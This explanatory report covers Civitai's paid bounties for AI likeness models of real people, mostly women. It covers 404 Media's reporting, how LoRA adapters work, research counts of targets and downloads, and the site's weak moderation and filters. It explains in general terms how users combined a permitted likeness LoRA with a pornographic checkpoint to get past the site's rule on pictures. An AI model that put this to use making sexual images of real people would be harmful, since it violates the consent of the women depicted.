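# Civitai's paid bounties for AI models of real women

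## How the bounties worked and what 404 Media reported

Civitai is a website where people share AI models that generate images. Justin Maier, a developer in Boise, Idaho, started it in 2022. The trade site Voicebot reported in *Stable Diffusion Synthetic Media Hub Civitai Raises $5.1M* (2023) that by November 2023 the company counted three million registered members and 10 million visitors a month. That autumn Civitai added a feature called bounties, which let users publicly ask for a model or an image and offer a reward for the best submission. Some users asked for models of real people. In November 2023 the technology news site 404 Media reported that these people were almost exclusively women, and that at least one was a private person with no significant presence online.

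In this report, a likeness model is a model file trained to make images of one identifiable real person. A deepfake bounty is a request for such a file, or for an image of such a person, whether or not the request is sexual. Nonconsensual intimate imagery means sexual or nude images of a person, real or synthetic, made or shared without that person's consent. Civitai's rules prohibited sexual depictions of real people but did not prohibit likeness models, and this difference caused much of the trouble with the bounties.

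### Checkpoints and LoRAs

A checkpoint is an image-generation model that works on its own. The best-known checkpoints on Civitai in 2023 were versions of Stable Diffusion, a family of models from Stability AI. Models of this type learn to remove noise that has been added to pictures. After training, they can turn noise into a new picture that matches a text prompt. Stable Diffusion is an open model, so anyone can download its weights (the numbers it learned in training) and run or alter it on a private computer. With a closed model, users go through the developer, who can filter the output. Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025), in *Deepfakes on Demand*, point out that such filters do little once a user runs an open model at home.

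A general checkpoint will not produce a reliable likeness of someone who hardly appears in its training pictures. Further training on photographs of that person can fix this, but retraining every weight in a large model takes a lot of memory and produces a new file as large as the old one. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, avoids both problems. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) introduced the method for language models, and hobbyists later used it for images. The resulting file, also called a LoRA, is a small add-on that changes what a checkpoint can depict.

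The method rests on a conjecture about what further training does. A neural network keeps its weights in large tables, or matrices. Call one of them W. Ordinary retraining adds some change to W, and that change is a matrix of the same size. Hu and colleagues supposed that the change a model needs for one narrow task has a low rank, meaning that a small number of independent patterns is enough to describe it. If so, two thin matrices multiplied together can stand in for the full one:

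W′ = W + BA

Here W′ is the adapted matrix. If W has d rows and k columns, then B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns, where the chosen rank r is much smaller than d or k. Training leaves W unchanged and adjusts only A and B. B starts as all zeros, so BA is also zero and the adapted model is initially identical to the original.

A 1,024 by 1,024 matrix holds 1,048,576 numbers. At rank 16, A and B each hold 1,024 × 16 = 16,384 numbers, so there are 32,768 to train, about 3% of the original. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) gives the general count as the rank times the sum of inputs and outputs, and notes that LoRA suits vision models as well as language models. Doubling the rank doubles the count, so the saving depends on how much change the maker allows.

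Training takes less memory because the software keeps running records only for the numbers it is adjusting. When Hu and colleagues adapted GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion weights, memory use in training fell from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes. The saved file shrank from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes because it held only A and B. These ratios are unlikely to hold for Stable Diffusion, since they come from a very large model at a very low rank, but the same reasoning applies.

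W itself never changes, so a user can also add BA, remove it and add another pair of matrices in its place. Hu and colleagues noted that this saves storage. One copy of GPT-3 with a hundred adaptations would take up about 354 gigabytes, compared with 35 terabytes for a hundred full copies. On a site like Civitai, it also meant that a person who already had a checkpoint needed only one more small download to start making pictures of a particular woman.

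Likeness models have become very easy to make. Hawkins and colleagues read model descriptions and tutorials, and found claims that making one takes only 20 photographs, a consumer-grade computer and about 15 minutes. The time comes from a tutorial, and the researchers did not test it because, for ethical reasons, they trained no models and generated no images. They had firmer evidence on file types, finding that 80% of the models Civitai users had tagged "Celebrity" by the end of 2024 were LoRAs.

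Many people have more than twenty photographs on a social media account. *Inside the AI Porn Marketplace Where Everything and Everyone Is for Sale*, a 404 Media investigation from earlier in 2023, quoted Hany Farid, who studies image forensics at the University of California, Berkeley. Farid said deepfakes at first threatened people with a large digital footprint, but now threatened "anyone with even a modest digital footprint."

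### From request to file

Before October 2023, someone who wanted a likeness model that did not yet exist had to make it or find someone willing to. Bounties let them post the request publicly and offer payment. *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer, 2026) gives the fullest account of how bounties worked, based on a collection of those publicly listed on the site. The earliest in the collection dates from 15 October 2023.

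The user who posted a bounty, whom the site called a supporter, wrote a title and description, uploaded example images to show what the result should look like, set a deadline and chose what to request. The choices included complete models, LoRAs, images, videos and collections of training data. About three in five bounties asked for a LoRA, which could be used to make pictures, and relatively few asked for a finished picture.

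The supporter also offered a reward in Buzz, Civitai's virtual currency, which users could buy at about 1,000 for one US dollar and spend on the site. While the bounty was active, other users could comment on it, follow it and submit competing entries. If the supporter rewarded one or more entries, the bounty counted as awarded. Otherwise, it expired. When the data were collected, 84% of the bounties had ended in an award and 14% had expired.

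Ghosh and colleagues put the average reward between five and six dollars, for sexual and non-sexual requests alike. They treat this as a lower bound, because comments under the bounties suggest that some supporters also paid other entrants unofficially. The dollar figures also reflect the purchase price of Buzz, which may differ from its value to the person who won it. Tips, the other way of paying a maker in Buzz, came to even less. Hawkins and colleagues found that all the "Celebrity" models on the site had together received about 1.5 million Buzz in tips, or roughly $1,500, spread over tens of thousands of files. People were evidently making likeness models for very little or for nothing. A bounty let a supporter with no technical skill name a target whom no hobbyist had thought of, and five dollars was apparently enough to get several people to try.

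Unlike a single commissioned picture, a commissioned LoRA can keep producing images for as long as anyone has a copy. Ghosh and colleagues stress that others can share and use these files well after the original transaction. A supporter's one payment could therefore let anyone who later obtained the file make images of the same woman. Similar sites, such as PixAI and TensorArt, also let users share and remix AI images, but according to the same researchers they had no comparable system of paid requests.

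### How two permitted models made a forbidden image

Civitai had a rule about real people when the bounties began. The version that Hawkins and colleagues later quoted strictly prohibits "portraying people in any mature or suggestive context" and adds that everyone has a right to their own likeness. Voicebot's November 2023 article also mentions restrictions on suggestive content and on generating images of real people on the site without permission. For pictures displayed on Civitai, the rule was a ban on sexual deepfakes.

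The rule covered what visitors could see on the site, including the sample images makers used to advertise their models, but it did not apply to the model files in the same way. Civitai allowed likeness models whose pages showed a woman fully dressed. It also allowed pornographic models that depicted nobody in particular, since it permitted sexual content in general. A user could download both kinds of model.

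A likeness LoRA is an add-on that changes a checkpoint's weights but leaves its other abilities in place. If the checkpoint can already produce pornography, or a second add-on enables it to, the person's face can appear in the result. Users can do all of this on their own computers, where Civitai sees neither the prompt nor the picture. Gorwa and Veale (2023), in *Moderating Model Marketplaces*, a study of how such sites police what they host, observed that users could easily combine two hosted models to make images that the "Real People" rule forbade.

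There is good evidence that people used likeness models to make sexual images. In its earlier investigation, 404 Media described the practice as technically not allowed on Civitai, and reported seeing the resulting images on the site itself, on its Discord server, and elsewhere. Download counts don't show how people use the models in private, so no one outside can say what share of them were used this way.

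Gorwa and Veale explain why a host finds this difficult to judge. A moderator can infer the maker's intent from a model's title and description. This is the easiest approach, but a maker can easily defeat it by writing a bland description. A moderator can also wait for proof that someone has misused the model, which requires watching what happens outside the site, or judge its likely uses from what it can do, which takes foresight and staff. Gorwa and Veale note that the law has a similar problem. England and Wales have an offence of intimate image abuse that can apply where an image merely "appears" to show the victim, but it is unclear when a model should count as equivalent to an image it could produce.

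It is hard for a host to predict how people will use a general tool. This is less clearly a problem for a likeness model, which is made to depict one person. A host can ask whether that person agreed without predicting how the file will be used. Civitai's rules in 2023 did not require this agreement for hosting.

### The November 2023 report on bounties

404 Media's *Giant AI Platform Introduces 'Bounties' for Deepfakes of Real People* reported that many of the bounties posted on Civitai since the feature's launch sought to recreate the likeness of celebrities and social media influencers, "almost exclusively women". The article's opening account gives no tally to support that phrase, so it is a reporter's observation, but researchers later counted the targets and found a similar imbalance.

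404 Media also found at least one bounty for a private person with no significant public online presence. Engadget's *Controversial AI image platform Civitai dropped by its cloud computing provider*, a December 2023 story that followed a separate 404 Media investigation, summarised the bounty targets as celebrities, influencers and "a private citizen". This case shows that the system would accept such a request and that the barrier Farid had described as falling had fallen for at least one person who was not famous, but it cannot show how common such requests were.

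Michele Alves, an Instagram influencer who was the subject of a bounty, told 404 Media that she had dealt with misuse of her image for years but had never imagined this form of it. "I am very afraid of what this can become," she said. She did not know what measures she could take and worried about the effect on her mental health. She had no part in the transaction. A stranger had requested a model of her, others could compete to make it, and if they succeeded, she would have no way of knowing who had a copy.

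Engadget's summary says that users had used the feature to make nonconsensual deepfakes, many of them sexual. That goes further than a bounty alone can show. A bounty could request a model of someone's likeness without mentioning sex, and the model could still be used later to make a sexual image. It is much harder to tell from public pages whether a model was used to make pornography than whether the request was explicitly sexual.

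*Stable Diffusion Synthetic Media Hub Civitai Raises $5.1M* reports that, according to Civitai, only 10% of bounties involved the likenesses of real people. This does not contradict 404 Media, which wrote that there were "many" such bounties but did not say they were the majority. Ten percent is also a fairly large share for a feature a few weeks old. The figure does not show whether the people depicted had consented.

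### The investment and Civitai's defence

In the same week, 404 Media learned that the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), an early investor in Facebook and Lyft, had led a $5.1 million seed round for Civitai, and reported it in *Andreessen Horowitz Invests in Civitai, Which Profits From Nonconsensual AI Porn*. The firm regularly announces its investments but had not announced this one. However, the job board for portfolio companies on its website listed five jobs at Civitai, posted more than 30 days earlier.

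404 Media asked Andreessen Horowitz and Civitai about the investment. Andreessen Horowitz did not respond. A community engagement manager at Civitai replied over Discord that an announcement was coming shortly, and the company published a press release confirming the investment minutes after the inquiry. The reply suggests that the release was already being prepared, so the questions may have hastened it but not caused it. The public record does not show what the investors knew about the bounties when they invested, and the job listings suggest that the deal predated the controversy.

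The headline's charge that Civitai profited is easier to assess. The company sold Buzz for real money, and supporters offered Buzz for likeness models. At five or six dollars a bounty, the direct revenue from deepfake requests must have been small compared with a $5.1 million investment. A busier site with more models was also worth more to its owners, though nobody has estimated how much more.

Maier, by contrast, said in the funding announcement that people were looking for new ways to collaborate, share and learn about generative AI, and that they had found them on Civitai. He gave a longer defence in December 2023 to the journalist Sharon Goldman, who wrote about their conversation in *I interviewed the founder of Civitai*. He told her that the site had begun as a "passion project" for the open-source community around Stable Diffusion, and that the great majority of its users were LoRA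 enthusiasts making fan fiction, anime characters, fashion and the like. He thought that 404 Media's accusations were often misleading. He said that one of them, that 60% of the site's content was sexual or graphic, relied on June 2023 figures from a sample of 50,000 images, when Civitai's image generator was still in internal testing. The company now said that under 20% of posted content was rated PG-13 or above.

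Goldman asked why he had not barred sexual content and deepfakes. Maier, who grew up Mormon and said he was no great fan of pornography, answered with the New Testament parable in which servants leave the weeds standing until the harvest for fear of pulling up the wheat. He also made a technical argument that hobbyists who wanted better nudes had improved how models drew bodies in general, and that other users had merged those improvements into models for other purposes. A model that learned some parts of the body badly, he said, might draw hands badly too.

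That is a reason to tolerate pornographic models, if one accepts it. It has little to do with likeness models, because learning one named woman's face does not make a checkpoint better at drawing hands. The percentages have little bearing on the bounties either, because a site could be four-fifths innocuous and still host a paid request for a model of someone who had never heard of the site.

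## Who was targeted, who asked and how far the models spread

Journalists established that people were commissioning likeness models on Civitai, but researchers needed bulk copies of the site's public records to find out how many. Three groups obtained such records, all ending in December 2024 or January 2025, a few months before Civitai removed real-person content. Ghosh and colleagues examined the bounties in a study published in January 2026. Hawkins and colleagues published a count of the likeness models on offer and their downloads in May 2025. *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (Wagner and Cetinic, 2025), first released that same month and later revised, covered the whole site, with records of 40.6 million images and 231,252 models.

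### Counting the requests

Ghosh and colleagues gathered 4,847 bounties posted between 15 October 2023 and 30 January 2025, a period that includes Civitai's August 2024 ban on deepfake bounties. Civitai rates pictures on a film-style scale of PG, PG-13, R, X and XXX. The researchers classed a bounty as NSFW ("not safe for work") if any of its example pictures was rated R or higher, and as SFW ("safe for work") otherwise. By this rule, 43% of the bounties were NSFW.

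The researchers identified requests for real people in a second round of sorting. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI language model, assigned each SFW bounty one of eight themes based on its text and pictures. It labeled 315 as "human deepfake", and a human annotator checked each one and removed 16 that did not concern a real person. For the NSFW bounties, the researchers could submit only titles and descriptions, because OpenAI's models reject very explicit pictures. GPT-4.1 flagged 31 of these, and the annotator kept 24. This left 323 deepfake bounties (299 SFW and 24 NSFW), or 6.7% of the total. Civitai had put the share at 10% in November 2023, so the company does not seem to have understated it.

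The true number is probably somewhat higher, because the annotator reviewed only the bounties GPT-4.1 had flagged. GPT-4.1 probably missed few SFW requests, since it matched the annotator on all 12 deepfake bounties in a test sample of 150 SFW bounties. But it wasn't tested on explicit bounties, and it could easily have missed one whose supporter attached a woman's photographs without naming her in the text. The explicit count of 24 is therefore less reliable than the SFW count.

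The SFW label describes a bounty's example pictures. A supporter who wants a LoRA of an actress may well attach ordinary photographs of her, since they show the likeness, and the finished file can still be used to make sexual images. The researchers gave "human deepfake" priority over every other theme when sorting, so a bounty with tame pictures and a written request for nudity would have been counted among the 299. Ghosh and colleagues point out that entrants may also submit explicit work nobody asked for. The 24 are the bounties that openly asked for something the site's rules forbade. The researchers could see requests but not what anyone did with a downloaded file, so the 24 cannot be used to work out how many commissions ended in sexual images.

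The average reward was $6.00 for NSFW bounties and $5.30 for SFW ones. These averages cover bounties of every kind, so it is unknown whether a real woman's likeness cost more than a cartoon character's.

### The notice on real-person requests

During this period, Civitai displayed an informational notice on at least some bounties that asked for a real person's likeness. Ghosh and colleagues found the notice on 85.6% of the SFW deepfake bounties and 58.3% of the NSFW ones. They regard its absence from the remaining NSFW bounties as a substantial gap in enforcement.

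The notice appeared on 256 of the 299 SFW bounties and 14 of the 24 NSFW bounties. A standard 95% confidence interval for the NSFW share runs from about 39% to 76%, so the difference between the groups is hard to attribute to chance, but its size is very uncertain. Oddly, Civitai's system did worse on the requests that most plainly broke its rules. The check covered only whether the notice appeared, not whether it deterred anyone, and bounties with the notice were still open for entries.

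### Who the targets were

Of the 323 deepfake bounties, about 290 (roughly 90%) targeted women, just over 30 targeted men and one targeted a non-binary person. The high share of women is consistent with what 404 Media had observed in the feature's first weeks. Actors were by far the largest group, followed by influencers, adult performers, artists and models. Ghosh and colleagues think public figures are especially exposed because so many pictures of them are online. That may explain why supporters chose actors, but it cannot explain why they chose women, since there are also many photographs of male actors.

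Hawkins and colleagues found an even higher figure, 96%, which others often attribute to the wrong set of models. They did two counts. In the first, they collected all 34,439 models on Civitai that their makers had tagged "Celebrity", but did not label the subjects' gender. In the second, they searched Civitai and Hugging Face, a much larger general repository of AI models, for files with Stable Diffusion or Flux in the name. (Flux is a family of open image models that Black Forest Labs released in August 2024.) They dropped files that hardly anyone had downloaded and checked the names and descriptions of the remaining 15,349 by hand. They found 2,083 likeness models, fewer than 200 of them on Hugging Face. Judging by the subjects' names, 2,008 of the 2,083, or 96%, depicted women. The researchers saw no sign that any of the subjects had consented.

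The larger set was probably similar. Hawkins and colleagues looked up the subjects of its 100 most downloaded models and found 97 women, one man and two mixed groups. Forty-six of the models depicted people from film and television, 25 musicians, 14 adult performers and 13 internet personalities. Across the whole set, makers used the tag "female" 6,883 times and "male" 99 times, although most used neither.

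Wagner and Cetinic tried to identify as many targets as they could. Civitai had flagged 33,804 adapters (LoRAs and similar add-on files), about 15% of the total, as depicting a real "person of interest". Hawkins and colleagues found a similar number, 34,439, using a different marker. The close match is reassuring because makers choose their own tags and can leave "Celebrity" off. Wagner and Cetinic cleaned up the file names and used three language models to identify each person's name, country, gender and profession. They kept an entry only when at least two models agreed on the name and country and all three agreed on the gender. After merging duplicates, they had 8,243 people. Actors were the largest group among both men and women, followed by adult performers among the women and public figures among the men. The most common countries were the United States, the United Kingdom and Japan,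 where many of the targets were voice actors.

All of these methods work best on famous people. A language model can recognise a film star from a file name, but not somebody's former classmate. Wagner and Cetinic acknowledge that their method can identify only people with a public record. The evidence on less-known targets is therefore thin and comes mostly from single cases. 404 Media found only one private person. Hawkins and colleagues found a "Celebrity" model of an Instagram user with fewer than 10,000 followers. They also counted 1,165 models with an Instagram tag, 504 with a YouTube tag and a few hundred each for Twitch and TikTok. Some of these subjects were not celebrities in the ordinary sense, but nobody has worked out how many.

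Ghosh and colleagues also found four bounties in which the target was supposedly the supporter or the supporter's spouse. When other users questioned the ethics of one request, the supporter replied that it was acceptable because the pictures showed their wife. She may have been their wife, but Civitai had no procedure for her to confirm this or object.

### Requesters and makers

A fairly small group of supporters posted most of the deepfake bounties. The busiest 20% accounted for 56% of them, compared with 53% of SFW bounties and 49% of NSFW bounties. Ghosh and colleagues also calculated a Gini coefficient, a measure best known from studies of income inequality:

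G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ| / (2n Σᵢ xᵢ)

Here xᵢ is the number of bounties that supporter i posted and n is the number of supporters. The top line adds up the differences in bounty counts between every pair of supporters, and the bottom line scales the result. G is 0 if everyone posted the same number and approaches 1 if one person posted nearly all of them. It was 0.45 for deepfake bounties, 0.41 for SFW bounties and 0.37 for NSFW bounties. For example, if ten supporters had posted 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 6 and 9 bounties, the top two would account for 15 of the 27, or 56%, and G would be 0.45.

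Some supporters made many requests, but most made only one or two, and requests were spread only slightly more unevenly than for other bounties. If Civitai had banned the most active fifth of supporters, 44% of the requests would have remained.

Uploads of likeness models were spread more unevenly across accounts. Hawkins and colleagues found that 2,804 accounts had uploaded the 34,439 "Celebrity" models, an average of about 12 each. About half of the accounts, 1,397, had uploaded only one model each, which together made up 4% of the total. The rest averaged more than 23, and one account had uploaded 975. Hawkins and colleagues suggest that sites could slow the supply by banning prolific makers, and the upload figures give this some support. However, even the account with 975 models was responsible for less than 3% of the total.

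### Downloads and growth

By the end of 2024, users had downloaded the "Celebrity" models 14.9 million times. The 100 most popular models accounted for about 1.4 million of these downloads, just under a tenth. The rest averaged around 390 downloads each, so demand extended well beyond a few stars. The download count is a poor measure of harm, because one person may have downloaded hundreds of models and never used most of them, while another may have made thousands of pictures with one. It does show how many copies left the site, and deleting the originals later would not remove those copies.

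The supply grew quickly. The first "Celebrity" model appeared in November 2022, the month Civitai launched, and users added almost 2,400 in December 2024 alone. Uploads jumped in August 2024, when Flux came out, and Hawkins and colleagues believe that its better pictures and easier adaptation were responsible. That explanation fits the timing and the second sample, in which 44% of the Flux LoRAs uploaded to Civitai in December 2024 depicted real people. But uploads had been rising well before Flux, so it can account for only part of the increase.

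Makers seldom advertised a sexual purpose. About one in seven "Celebrity" models had the tag "sexy", but only 77 had "nude" and 46 had "nsfw". In the hand-labelled sample, 257 likeness models, or 12%, had names that also indicated sexual content, usually because the subject was an adult performer. Hawkins and colleagues suspect that other makers disguised the purpose to stay within the rules. Some makers were more open in their descriptions, and one wrote that training on an NSFW dataset had biased the model's output toward NSFW content.

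### Comparing the NSFW figures

Wagner and Cetinic report that the NSFW share of images on Civitai rose from 41% in January 2023 to 80% in December 2024. This share is not directly comparable with the 43% of bounties that Ghosh and colleagues classed as NSFW, because it covers posted images rather than requests and the two studies used different cut-offs. Wagner and Cetinic counted everything above PG, and PG-13 on Civitai includes revealing clothes, violence and light gore. Ghosh and colleagues started at R, where partial nudity begins, and reached 48% after adding bounties whose text asked for adult material. A picture of a woman in a bikini could therefore count as NSFW in the first study and SFW in the second. Wagner and Cetinic treat "NSFW" as practically a synonym for pornography on Civitai, which is hard to reconcile with so low a threshold.

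The NSFW share rose in both studies. Ghosh and colleagues found that NSFW requests made up more than half of each week's bounties by September 2024. In the image data, the NSFW share stayed near 50% for most of 2023, climbed steeply from that autumn until the following summer, and then levelled off at about 80%.

In December 2023, Civitai claimed that under 20% of posted content was rated PG-13 or above. Wagner and Cetinic's monthly figures, which use the same threshold, put the share at 56% of images posted that month. Civitai may have been counting something other than images. It may also have re-rated older images before Wagner and Cetinic collected the ratings more than a year later, but the re-rating would have to have been very extensive to explain the difference.

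### The argument about gendered harm

Wagner and Cetinic conclude more broadly from their data that tools for personalising image models have made the sexual exploitation of women seem normal. They use the philosopher Kate Manne's definition of misogyny as a set of hostile mechanisms that reinforce patriarchal power, rather than a feeling of hatred. Under this definition, they need to show that Civitai's tools and incentives reinforce that power, but not that its users hate women.

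Researchers found that sexualised depictions of women are common among the 30 most downloaded adapters. Makers add tags such as "female" and "sexy" even to adapters for artistic style, probably because these tags attract viewers. Civitai let users tip makers in Buzz and ran a leaderboard for makers of celebrity models. The software that writes captions for training pictures often uses a vocabulary from an anime image board that includes many sexual terms. The researchers also gave the ten most popular checkpoints the single-word prompts "woman" and "man", and the results showed stronger gender bias than those from the original base models at identical settings.

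The caption vocabulary matters less for models of real people than for the site in general. It appeared in more than 70% of the roughly 11,000 popular models whose captions the researchers could trace, but in only 42.6% of those depicting real people. Tips are a weak incentive, since all the "Celebrity" models together had earned about $1,500. The leaderboard may have mattered more than tips to someone with hundreds of uploads.

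The researchers ran age and gender recognition software on a random 0.1% of the images. In December 2024 it detected nearly six women for every man, with an average estimated age of 24 for the women and 31 for the men. Between January and December of that year, the share of women who were in images rated above PG rose from 69% to 86%, while the share of men rose from 48% to 75%. Images of men had therefore become more sexual too, and faster. The site's output is so one-sided mainly because it shows many more women than men.

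The word "normalises" is the hardest part to support. Wagner and Cetinic show that sexual content and likeness models were common, growing and rewarded, but they did not measure what users considered acceptable before or after joining. People who already wanted such images may simply have gathered on a site that allowed them, since the large closed services did not. The sexual material also did not drive out everything else, as the number of PG images posted each month grew about 70-fold over the same two years, while the rest grew about 400-fold. Wagner and Cetinic call their observations partial and specific to one platform.

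Many of the requests behind the nine-to-one ratio could well reflect only the tastes of a mostly male, mostly heterosexual user base, but they would still be just as much of an imposition on the women concerned. Evidence from elsewhere also suggests that desire is only part of the motive. ISD's *Mapping the Nudify Tools Ecosystem* (2026), a report on apps that turn ordinary photographs into fake nudes, analysed requests for such images and the discussions around them. ISD concluded that control and power were more fundamental than sexual gratification, and that a common aim was to humiliate the woman by posting the result in public. These findings do not come from Civitai's bounties, where a supporter who wanted to degrade someone had no need to admit it.

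Wagner and Cetinic write that a pornographic deepfake may be anything from a nuisance to a cause of suicide or murder, depending on the victim's circumstances. For the worst outcomes, they cite research on sextortion and a news report of a father who killed his daughter over her TikTok videos. Neither involves a likeness model, so the danger is an inference. It is a reasonable one where a family or community punishes women for sexual images and may not care whether the images are real.

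## Civitai's rules and filters, and where they failed

Civitai began with very few rules. In January 2023, soon after the site went online, its staff told users on Reddit that they had copied their terms of service from a standard hosting agreement and that "none of us are lawyers." According to *Moderating Model Marketplaces*, the company published a much longer content policy in the middle of that year. Users had been complaining about the lack of moderation, and the company may also have wanted to look respectable to investors. The policy banned pictures of sexual violence and child abuse, and had separate pages of rules on minors and on real people.

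### A rule about pictures

Civitai's rules barred pictures of real people, including celebrities, in anything other than "conservative high school dress code". Amazon's image-recognition software scanned every uploaded picture for mature content. A human moderator was also supposed to review each new picture from a model labeled as depicting a real person before the picture appeared on the site.

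These checks had some effect, since Gorwa and Veale found many complaints about deleted models and pictures on Civitai's forum. But the human review seems to have depended on uploaders labelling their own models, and people who meant to break the rules had little reason to label theirs. Civitai reportedly had fewer than ten employees, and it seemed more willing to delete files than to ban the users who posted them.

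The rule's larger gap was that it covered pictures but not models, so users could still combine two permitted models at home. Hawkins and colleagues write in their abstract that likeness models violated the hosting sites' terms, but their closer reading shows that this was true of Hugging Face and not, strictly, of Civitai.

Stricter enforcement may also have moved some of the activity out of public view. Gorwa and Veale quote a user who had just spent an hour downloading AI models of celebrities for fear that Civitai would delete them, and who defended celebrity pictures as fan art. In November 2023 Civitai extended its content rules to everything its image generator produced, apparently even if the user never posted it. Civitai still could not control pictures that users made on their own computers.

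### Removal on request

Civitai said in its policy that it did not condone depictions of people without their explicit consent, and it let people request the removal of models of themselves. On most bounties for real people, it displayed a notice that limited users to making work-safe images for non-commercial use, even though the bounties offered payment for the work. The notice also gave the person depicted, or a legal representative, a way to have the bounty taken down.

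This process left all the searching to the person depicted. She had to know that the site existed, find one file among tens of thousands, and keep checking for new ones. As researchers describe them, neither the policy nor the notice provided for telling her that a model or a bounty existed. A film star might have lawyers or fans who would spot one, but a private person probably would not have that help. A commentary on the bounties, republished by AIPressRoom, argued that relying on victims to report such material sets the bar "incredibly low" for a company that makes money from it.

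Deleting a model also did not remove copies that people had already downloaded. In April 2024 Civitai launched a private storage feature called Vault, and its announcement promised users that they could still access a favourite model after it was deleted from the site. Gorwa and Veale thought the feature seemed designed to resist moderation. If the promise covered likeness models, a successful removal request would have taken down the public page but left copies in users' Vaults.

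An earlier dispute gives some idea of how Civitai treated people who objected. In late 2022, when the company was only weeks old, an illustrator known as SamDoesArts complained about a model that imitated the illustrator's style. Civitai staff replied by email that the complaint had inspired many more such models, and announced a contest to choose the best one. They later called the email a "snarky retort" meant to further the conversation. The dispute was about artistic style, not anyone's face, but the reply could have discouraged women from complaining about models of themselves.

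### OctoML and the leaked messages

Civitai also offered an image generator on its website. 404 Media's *Civitai and OctoML Introduce Radical New Measures to Stop Abuse* reports that the generator was run on Amazon's servers by OctoML, a Seattle startup that had raised $132 million to help other companies run machine-learning models. A company could therefore inspect both the prompts and the resulting images, which it could not do when people generated images on their own computers.

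On 5 December 2023, about three weeks after the bounty reports, 404 Media published an investigation based on leaked OctoML documents and Slack messages. 404 Media's *a16z Funded AI Platform Generated Images* reports that the internal chats described some of the generator's output as images that "could be categorized as child pornography". PetaPixel's *AI Image Generator Dropped by Computing Provider Over Nonconsensual Nude Pictures* (2023) adds that the messages singled out the third most downloaded model on Civitai, which was labelled a "pretty SFW model" but produced what the messages called "unethical/shocking content". Because the label made the model seem harmless, a review of labels would not have caught it.

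Best of AI's *a16z funded AI platform generated images*, a summary of the investigation, reports that OctoML co-founder Thierry Moreau had raised concerns internally. Employees repeatedly debated the legal risk in a Slack channel about AI ethics, but OctoML kept the contract. 404 Media also saw prompts in which Civitai users tried to make sexual images of children or nonconsensual sexual images of real people.

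The phrase "could be categorized" expresses an executive's worry. No court had ruled on the images, and American courts had barely tested the legality of AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. The messages are much better evidence of what OctoML knew than of whether the images were illegal, because its staff wrote them for one another and had no reason to exaggerate.

After the report appeared, OctoML at first indicated that it would keep working with Civitai while adding safeguards, according to Engadget. Later that week it put a filter on everything it generated for the site. The filter was meant to block all explicit images of real or invented people, and 404 Media tried to generate a nude and could not. A Civitai community manager told users that the filter was "very conservative" and would probably block safe pictures as well. Civitai linked to OctoML's contact form and encouraged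 users to complain there. On Saturday 9 December, OctoML announced that it was ending the relationship, in line with its "commitment to ensuring the safe and responsible use of AI."

OctoML's employees had described the problem before it became public, so publicity explains the timing better than any new discovery. OctoML's filter was also the bluntest control anyone applied to Civitai in this period, and apparently an effective one. It did not have to determine whether a woman in a picture was real or how old she was. But Civitai could look for another supplier, and told users it wanted one "who believes in the open source way". By that Saturday morning, it said it had found a possible replacement and that NSFW generation might return the next day.

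### The automatic add-on and the list of names

Civitai introduced two measures of its own on the day of the investigation. The first was an embedding, a small add-on that steers a model's output, intended to keep children out of sexual images. Civitai already offered an optional embedding for users who wanted less explicit pictures, but users could not turn the new one off. The system applied it whenever it detected a mature theme or keyword in a prompt. Civitai described it as an additional safeguard that worked as far as the technology allowed.

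An archived copy of the add-on's page shows that the system had applied the add-on to more than 1.4 million images by the evening of 5 December. This figure counts the images that triggered the precaution and doesn't measure how many illegal images it prevented. Outsiders could hardly test that, because any failure might itself be an illegal image.

The number does help estimate how often people used the generator for mature content. Civitai told Goldman that month that users were making three million images a day. If the add-on had been running for about a day, the system had found a mature theme in the prompts for nearly half of them. Civitai's much lower public figure for mature content covered only posted images, and people evidently did not post everything they made. The detector may also have been oversensitive, so half is only a rough guess.

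The second measure blocked prompts that combined certain celebrities' names with sexual terms. When 404 Media tested it two days later, it stopped requests for two very famous singers, but the generator still produced sexual images of other celebrities. A longer list of names would have covered more actresses, but not a private person like the one 404 Media had found among the bounty targets, because Civitai had no reason to know her name.

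In the interview with Goldman, Maier also pointed to a new safety centre on the website and to "Three Strikes" and "Zero Tolerance" policies. The policies addressed the criticism that Civitai deleted files but took no action against the users. They could do little about likeness models, because uploading one still did not break Civitai's rules.

### Two standards of enforcement

In 2024 Civitai committed to the Safety by Design principles of Thorn, a non-profit that develops technology against child sexual abuse. The principles aim to keep AI companies from contributing to the creation and spread of child sexual abuse material. Hawkins and colleagues cite a later progress update in which Civitai reported that it had blocked 400 attempts to upload models optimised for making such material, and was removing about five to ten models a month.

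Civitai also prohibited photorealistic depictions of minors. The researchers judged that this rule "appears well-enforced" because they found no model designed to produce them. They relied on models' names, tags and descriptions, so they could have missed a model whose maker had disguised its purpose. Their finding also covers only models made for that purpose, and the leaked messages were about a model with a harmless label. Still, the researchers would probably have noticed an open trade in such models, like the one in likeness models of adults.

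Civitai's terms of service began to prohibit bounties for depictions of real people between 17 and 22 August 2024, according to Ghosh and colleagues. Requests continued, and both SFW and NSFW deepfake bounties were still on the site when the researchers wrote up their study, published in January 2026. They give no count of requests before and after the change, so the ban may have reduced the number.

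Civitai probably recognised the requests, since most of them carried its notice about real people. Either software had detected these requests or the supporters had disclosed them, so the site had the information it needed to close the bounties.

The ban also applied only to requests, so for another nine months Civitai's terms still allowed users to upload a model of an actress, though they could no longer post a bounty for one. Uploads of likeness models jumped in the month of the ban.

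Hawkins and colleagues take Civitai's record on minors as a sign that takedowns can work when a site enforces them proactively. That seems right, though a ban on likeness models would probably have been harder to enforce and led to more mistakes. Civitai was removing a handful of child-abuse models a month, whereas this ban would have meant removing tens of thousands of models. Makers of celebrity models also put the celebrity's name in the title because the site let them, and some would have become more secretive under a ban. But these difficulties do not explain why Civitai had not tried to extend its policy on adults, which covered only pictures, to include models, as its policy on minors did.

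### Moderating a tool

Gorwa and Veale would find the difference less surprising. When a social network removes a photograph, it removes the harmful content itself, whereas a model is a tool whose harmful output may appear much later on another site or on a private computer. A model can also have uses that nobody wants to prevent.

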